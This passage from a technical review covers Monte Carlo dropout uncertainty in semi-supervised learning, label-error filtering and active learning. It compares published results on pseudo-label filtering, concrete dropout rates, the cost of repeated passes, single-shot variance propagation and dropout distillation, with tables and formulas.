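Pseudo-labelling usually treats the predicted class as if it were a true label, whereas the mean teacher uses probabilities as targets. The network trains on the labelled data, labels the unlabelled data, adds some of its own labels to the training set, and repeats. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve et al., 2021) argues that pseudo-labelling had performed poorly because badly calibrated networks assign high confidence to wrong labels. Its method uses Monte Carlo dropout to find and exclude labels that are uncertain despite their high confidence. The method did well against other semi-supervised methods of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

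The idea has spread to other tasks and other measures of uncertainty. *Seq-UPS* (2022) applies it to reading text in images, and keeps an image with its predicted text only if the uncertainty is at or below a fixed threshold. *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) replaces the dropout score with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes instead of a single class.

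Mukherjee and Awadallah adapted self-training to text in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Text Classification with Few Labels* (2020). A teacher model labels each text over T stochastic passes. The method selects texts using the expected entropy and mean prediction, and the user can favour easy or hard ones. The student's loss gives more weight to texts on which the teacher's predictions varied little, so a hard text can enter the training set but count less than an easy one.

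Dropout entropy can also filter human-supplied labels. In *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) deliberately mislabelled some training images, usually as a similar class. They started from confident learning, a method that removes a label when a network that has not trained on that image confidently predicts another class. Their version averages predictions over five stochastic passes and removes a label only if the entropy is also no higher than a class average.

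The table gives the accuracy on clean test images after training with 5% wrong labels. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data set | No labels removed | Confident learning | With dropout entropy | Share of removed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.6% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 20.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.8% | 56.4% | 57.7% | 16.5% |

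The last column shows the version with entropy. Adding entropy improved on confident learning each time, but on Tiny-ImageNet keeping every image would have worked better. The method removed about 3,800 mislabeled images there, along with about 19,000 correctly labeled ones.

Jakubik and colleagues also compare averaged passes with a single pass while keeping everything else the same, which few studies do. On CIFAR-10 with 5% wrong labels, averaging raised the share of removed labels that were wrong from 33.7% to 46.7%, but lowered the share of wrong labels found from 92.0% to 88.8%. Averaging may improve the ranking, or it may only make the method more cautious by lowering the confidence of its predictions. Testing a stricter threshold on the single pass would have distinguished these explanations.

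### Confident errors

All these filters rely on the network's own uncertainty, so they cannot distinguish confident errors from confident correct predictions. Suppose a teacher network labels 1,000 voxels. It is confident about 900, of which 27 are wrong, and uncertain about the other 100, of which 40 are wrong. Dropping the uncertain voxels lowers the error rate of the targets from 6.7% to 3.0%, but all 27 confident errors remain. A lower uncertainty threshold would remove many correct targets along with any of those errors.

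These errors feed back through the teacher. If the teacher gives a wrong class 0.95 at some voxel and the student gives it 0.60, the consistency loss pulls the student towards 0.95. The teacher is an average of recent students, so it also becomes more confident in the wrong class. Once the two agree, the consistency loss and its gradient are zero at that voxel. Only the labelled scans can then correct the error, and only if they contain something similar. With exp(−u) as the weight, a prediction of 0.99 keeps 95% of the full weight whether it is right or wrong.

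Yu and colleagues expect their method to reduce the model's overall uncertainty. It probably does, but the feedback also lowers the entropy of confident errors, so lower uncertainty is not evidence that the targets have improved. In the worst case, as with the cough detector in *SECURE-AI*, the filter would select for errors.

Researchers have called this feedback confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the whole predicted distribution as the target, which worked better than using the top class alone. If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.6, a soft target keeps that value, whereas a hard label raises it to 1. Soft targets make low-confidence errors less damaging but do little about high-confidence ones, whose soft and hard labels are nearly the same.

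*Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2021) resets the network's weights before each round of pseudo-labelling. Without the reset, the network would keep the errors it has already learned. With it, the network has to relearn them from the pseudo-labels, and may not do so if the wrong labels conflict with the rest of the data. Together with a gradual schedule for adding pseudo-labels, resetting the weights gave 94.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images.

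Another remedy is to use models that make different mistakes. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023) selects pseudo-labels that remain well supported across a variety of fitted models, partly to limit the accumulation of errors. Zheng and colleagues similarly train their paired networks on different labelled images. Copies of one network thinned by dropout are less useful here because they tend to make the same mistakes.

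*Exploring Probabilistic Models for Semi-supervised Learning* (Wang, 2023) replaces dropout with neural processes, which learn a distribution over functions and sample several predictions from it. Wang reports that neural processes estimated uncertainty faster than Monte Carlo dropout and, in segmentation, were also more accurate and gave better uncertainty estimates. Speed matters more here than in ordinary use because the filter uses new estimates throughout training. But a neural process that is confidently wrong would pass on its errors in the same way.

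### Asking for the label instead

Active learning uses the same entropy in the opposite way, selecting the unlabelled examples with the highest entropy for a person to label. A poor choice wastes some of the labeller's time. High entropy is more dangerous in pseudo-labelling, where the network supplies the label itself and a poor choice teaches it something false.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) started with 20 labelled MNIST digits. They repeatedly trained a small network with dropout, scored the remaining images with Monte Carlo dropout, and added the ten highest-scoring images, with their true labels, to the training set. The table gives the number of images acquired to reach a given test error, averaged over three runs.

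| Score for choosing images | Images for 10% error | Images for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the confidence of the mean prediction | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Average standard deviation across passes | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

Choosing images by predictive entropy reduced the number needed to reach 10% error by 35%, and the number needed to reach 5% error by 57%. This was a much clearer benefit than any of the semi-supervised filters gave. Choosing by the confidence of the mean prediction required even fewer images. The standard deviation, which measures only how much the passes vary, was not much better than chance early on.

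Digits are a favourable case because few are truly ambiguous. On data with much aleatoric uncertainty, the labeller may not be able to classify a high-entropy image reliably either, and the network would learn little from the label. Selecting images by mutual information instead avoids this problem in principle.

Choosing images by their separate scores also ignores how similar the images are. *BatchBALD* (2019) tested mutual information on a version of MNIST that contained repeated digits with slight noise. The highest-scoring images were often near copies, so the labeller labelled almost the same image several times, and the method did worse than random choice. Entropy would have the same problem, since near copies have nearly the same entropy. *BatchBALD* solves it by scoring the batch as a whole, so a second copy adds little to the total.

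*OFAL* (Khorsand and Pourahmadi, 2025) tries to combine active learning with pseudo-labelling and do without the labeller. It starts from unlabelled images that the network classifies confidently and assumes that the predicted classes are right. The network learns little from such images, so OFAL alters them to make the network less certain. It encodes each image as a point in the compressed space of an autoencoder, moves the point by gradient ascent on the mutual information while penalising large changes to the image, and decodes the point back into an image. OFAL then adds both the original and the altered image to the training set with the same predicted label.

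If the confident label was wrong, the method now produces more examples with the same wrong label, at the points where the network is easiest to sway. Khorsand and Pourahmadi also find that the most uncertain regions usually lie where two classes meet, so an image of a 4 that moves towards the border with 9 may come to look like a 9 and still enter the training set as a 4. The penalty on large changes makes this less likely, but detecting it would require a person or some other source of labels.

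## Choosing the dropout rate and the number of passes

Every method in the last three sections requires choosing a dropout rate and the number of passes, T. The dropout rate controls how much predictions can vary between passes. T determines the precision of the estimated mean prediction and accounts for most of the extra computation.

### What the dropout rate controls

Suppose the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" is 2, built up from equal contributions by several units. Software usually divides the signals of the kept units by 1 − r, where r is the dropout rate, so the average over passes stays at 2. The variance between passes is r/(1 − r) times the sum of the squared contributions, which gives these standard deviations:

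| Dropout rate | 16 units contributing 0.125 each | 4 units contributing 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Chavare notes that the spread collapses if the dropout rate is too low, and that too high a rate makes the model worse. The spread also depends on the weights, since doubling every contribution doubles it. Gal and colleagues point out that with a fixed rate, a network can only reduce its epistemic uncertainty by shrinking its weights. The weights must also fit the data, so the spread is a compromise between fitting the data and reducing uncertainty.

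One way to choose dropout rates is to try several, but each combination needs its own training run, and five candidate rates for each of three layers already make 125 combinations. Asgharnezhad and colleagues could run their 2025 searches because they trained only small networks on extracted features.

### Learning the rate

Concrete dropout learns a separate rate r_j for each dropout layer j during ordinary training. Its objective extends the dropout loss of Gal and Ghahramani:

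$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} -\ln p(y_b \mid x_b, \hat\omega_b) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\left[\frac{(1-r_j)\,l^2}{2}\lVert M_j\rVert^2 - n_j\,h(r_j)\right]$$

$$h(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Here n_j is the number of units that layer j can drop, and h is the entropy of a single unit's on-off mask, not of the predictions. The h term is constant when the rates are fixed and can be left out, but it is essential when they are learned. Noise makes the labels harder to fit, so the cross-entropy alone would tend to push the rates towards zero. The h term pulls them towards 0.5, where h is highest.

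The h term has less effect on the dropout rate as the training set grows. For a layer of 512 units, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the term by 0.188 nats per example with 1,000 training examples, but by only 0.004 with 50,000.

Gradient descent also needs a mask that changes smoothly with the rate, which an on-off switch does not. Gal and colleagues replace the switch with

$$z = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{0.1}\left[\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

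where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the layer multiplies the unit's signal by 1 − z. At r = 0.1, z is almost 0 when u is 0.5 and 0.999 when u is 0.95. The unit is therefore almost fully on or off in most passes, and off about 10% of the time. The constant 0.1 is a temperature, and lower values make the switch sharper.

Learning the dropout rates adds almost no computation, and each training step still uses a single stochastic pass. Gal and colleagues tested the method on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. The overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their union, was 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and predictions averaged over multiple passes, and 67.4% with learned rates. Calibration also improved. Starting rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final rates.

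Two recent engineering studies use a simpler objective that multiplies the sum of the h terms by a fixed coefficient. Chavare sets it to 0.001, and Tangsali and colleagues set it to 0.0001. The coefficient doesn't depend on n_j or N, so the pull towards 0.5 no longer weakens as the data grow. The coefficient is also a hyperparameter, so Chavare's description of the resulting uncertainty as "hyperparameter-free" is overstated.

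Learned rates don't guarantee an accurate network either. On airflow around wings, the concrete dropout network of Tangsali and colleagues had a mean relative error of 0.181, compared with 0.082 for a network without dropout. For their crash model, they picked the training epoch with the best validation accuracy. The rates were still changing at that epoch, so the amount of disagreement between passes depended on when accuracy peaked.

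Combining concrete dropout with a loss that penalises predictive entropy could also push the dropout rates down. Disagreement between passes usually raises the entropy, so gradient descent could reduce the entropy by switching off the dropout that is supposed to measure uncertainty.

### Where the dropout layers are

Many networks have few dropout layers or none, so users have to add them. Yu and colleagues added two to their heart-segmentation network, both with a rate of 0.5. One follows the deepest stage, where the image is most compressed, and the other follows the last stage before the output. Tangsali and colleagues placed dropout layers throughout a transformer, except in the input processing and the final output layer.

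The best layers for dropout are not obvious in advance. Gal and colleagues cite a grid search on Bayesian SegNet, another pixel-labelling network, in which dropout worked best in the middle layers, where most of the parameters are. The rates they learned on a different architecture were highest in the second and last layers and close to zero in the first and middle ones. In digit classifiers, the rates of the first two layers fell to zero only when there was plenty of training data. Removing dropout from early layers before training could therefore hurt when data are scarce.

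A learned dropout rate sets only the strength of the masking, and its effect on the prediction also depends on the weights and on all the later layers. Tangsali and colleagues therefore warn against using the rates to infer where the network is uncertain. Chavare draws this kind of inference from a crash model in which the 25 rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest rates were in the layers that bring in information about the shape of the part, and Chavare concludes that this pathway carries the most uncertainty.

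### The cost of T passes

Computing gradients in a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes. The training step also has to store the activations, the intermediate results needed to compute the gradients. The table compares the options, with T = 8 as an example.

| Use of the entropy | Computation, in forward passes | At T = 8 | Stored activations, in passes |
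|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Differentiated, everything stored | 3T | 24 | T |
| Differentiated, activations recomputed | 4T | 32 | 1 |
| Filter or weight only | T + 3 | 11 | 1 |

The method in the third row works because the entropy gradient for one pass depends on the other passes only through the mean prediction. A program can therefore run all T passes without storing activations, compute the mean prediction, then repeat the passes one at a time with the same masks and add up their gradients. This gives the exact gradient and uses only as much memory as one pass, but it takes a third more computation.

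Mendes and colleagues differentiate the entropy in their loss, so their method falls under the second or third row. For their two largest networks, they used automatic mixed precision, which reduces the memory for each pass by doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Yu and colleagues' filter falls under the last row. At T = 8, it takes about 3.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 8 to 11 times for methods that differentiate the entropy.

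All passes on an input are identical up to the first dropout layer, so the program needs to run the earlier layers only once. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) sped up their sampling this way in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*. If 90% of the computation comes before the first dropout layer, eight passes require as much computation as 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.7 full forward passes instead of 8. If only 10% comes before it, they require as much as 7.3. The same proportions apply to gradients and stored activations.

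The saving is therefore largest when dropout is near the output, but dropout there cannot capture uncertainty about the features. The skin cancer classifier of Shamsi and colleagues saves the most, because only the small network on top of the pretrained one has dropout. Yu and colleagues cannot make this saving, because they add fresh noise to the scan on every pass.

Published training times are little help in estimating how much time repeated passes add. Yu and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps on one graphics card but don't report how long this took. Chavare's dropout network took 2.6 hours to train, and an ensemble of ten networks took about 10 hours on a much faster card. But the dropout network used one pass per training step and 50 only for testing, so its training time doesn't include repeated passes.

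### How many passes are enough

Yu and colleagues chose T = 8 passes to balance the quality of the estimate against the speed of training. Jakubik and colleagues filtered labels with five passes. Evaluations after training can use more, such as the 20 to 32 passes of Tangsali and colleagues or the 128 of Ovadia and colleagues.

Tangsali and colleagues measured what extra passes add for one airflow prediction. The middle column gives the theoretical sampling error of a standard deviation, 1/√(2(T − 1)), which assumes the passes follow a Gaussian. The last column is the rank correlation between the spread of the passes and the actual error at each point.

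| Passes | Sampling error of the spread | Correlation with the actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.570 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.623 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.645 |
| 40 | 11% | 0.658 |

Going from 5 to 10 passes gave 60% of the total improvement. Random error also matters less in training than in this test, because each example is reused in later epochs with new masks and the errors partly cancel, although the downward bias of the entropy with few passes remains.

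### Calculating the spread in one pass

Sampling can be avoided altogether by calculating how dropout noise spreads through the network. Each unit then carries a mean E and a variance V instead of a single value. A dropout layer changes them to

$$E' = (1-r)E, \qquad V' = (1-r)V + r(1-r)E^2$$

and a layer of weights w_i with bias b changes them to

$$E' = \sum_i w_i E_i + b, \qquad V' = \sum_i w_i^2 V_i$$

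The unit from the first section has an output of 2, a weight of 3 and a dropout rate of 0.5, so its signal is 6 half the time and 0 the other half. The signal therefore has a mean of exactly 3 and a variance of exactly 9. The formula for V′ in the second line assumes that the incoming signals are independent, which is usually only approximately true in deeper layers. Units that set negative signals to zero require a further approximation, usually that their input is Gaussian.

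Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, applied a single-pass approximation of MC dropout to nine regression data sets. Its errors and log-likelihoods were close to those of 10,000 dropout passes on nearly all of them. It took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, while the 10,000 passes took 2 to 31 seconds.

That speed-up matters much less in training, where T is around 8. If sampling time is proportional to the number of passes, the calculation took as long as about 160 passes on the Boston housing data and 16 on the protein data. Postels and colleagues found that a more thorough version, which also tracks the correlations between units, took as long as about 175 passes on Boston housing. But these networks are tiny, so fixed overheads may account for much of the time.

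The version for classifiers is more relevant to predictive entropy. *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2023) added formulas for convolution, pooling and softmax layers, so that one pass approximates the mean prediction. Brach and colleagues ran the same trained weights in three ways on CIFAR-10. In the first two rows below, the network had trained on only five of the ten classes.

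| Measure | One deterministic pass | 50 dropout passes | Single-shot calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the 50-pass entropy, known classes | 0.931 | – | 0.981 |
| Correlation with the 50-pass entropy, new classes | 0.893 | – | 0.970 |
| Accuracy with all ten classes | 71.7% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| Cross-entropy with all ten classes | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Single-shot entropy distinguished new classes from known ones about as well as entropy from 20 passes. The first two columns also compare results with and without averaging, and averaging did better on both accuracy and cross-entropy. But the network was small and inaccurate, with dropout after every pooling layer, so the benefit may be smaller in a stronger network.

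The calculation is less accurate when dropout is far from the output. Postels and colleagues tried it on Bayesian SegNet with dropout in the middle layers. The calculated variance differed from the variance of 50 sampled passes by an average of 93.7% of the sampled variance, and it was almost always far too low. Yet ranking the pixels by either variance gave similar error rates. A filter that keeps the most certain half of the pixels could therefore use the calculated variance, but a filter with a fixed threshold would need a new one.

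Of the substitutes that need less computation, this one suits a training loop best. Its formulas are differentiable, it always uses the current weights, and it roughly doubles the stored activations regardless of the number of passes T it replaces. However, neither group trained a network with it. Residual networks, such as those of Mendes and colleagues, would be difficult because they add each block's input to its output. The two are correlated, so a calculation that treats them as independent would get the variance wrong.

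### Distilling many passes into one network

Another option is to train a second network to reproduce the average of many passes. In *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, Gurau, Bewley and Posner trained a 40-layer teacher on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.2 (reported as 0.8, the probability of keeping a unit). They ran it 100 times on every training image and averaged the logits. They then trained a student with the same architecture from scratch to match these averages, with an additional cross-entropy term for the true labels.

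| Network | Passes per image | Error | Calibration error | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, dropout off | 1 | 13.3% | 0.968 | 0.133 |
| Teacher | 10 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.266 |
| Teacher | 100 | 11.7% | 0.033 | 0.279 |
| Student | 1 | 10.0% | 0.093 | 0.445 |

Gurau and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. They don't explain the scale, so only the ratios are informative. The student's error is about a tenth of the single-pass teacher's but nearly three times that of the averaged passes. Averaging ten passes gave calibration as good as averaging 100.

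Averaging logits and then applying softmax gives the geometric mean of the passes, whereas predictive entropy uses the arithmetic mean, so the student's entropy does not estimate the teacher's predictive entropy. Averaging the probabilities instead would fix this. The student still had a higher mean entropy than the averaged teacher, so some of its entropy must come from the new loss or from training a second time.

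Producing the targets takes about as much computation as 33 epochs of ordinary training, which is modest compared with the 300 epochs that each network trained for. But the targets describe a teacher with fixed weights, and an entropy loss changes the weights at every step, so the targets would soon be out of date. Distillation suits pseudo-labelling better than an entropy loss because the teacher can stay fixed for a whole round. It can also reduce the computation needed to run a finished network.
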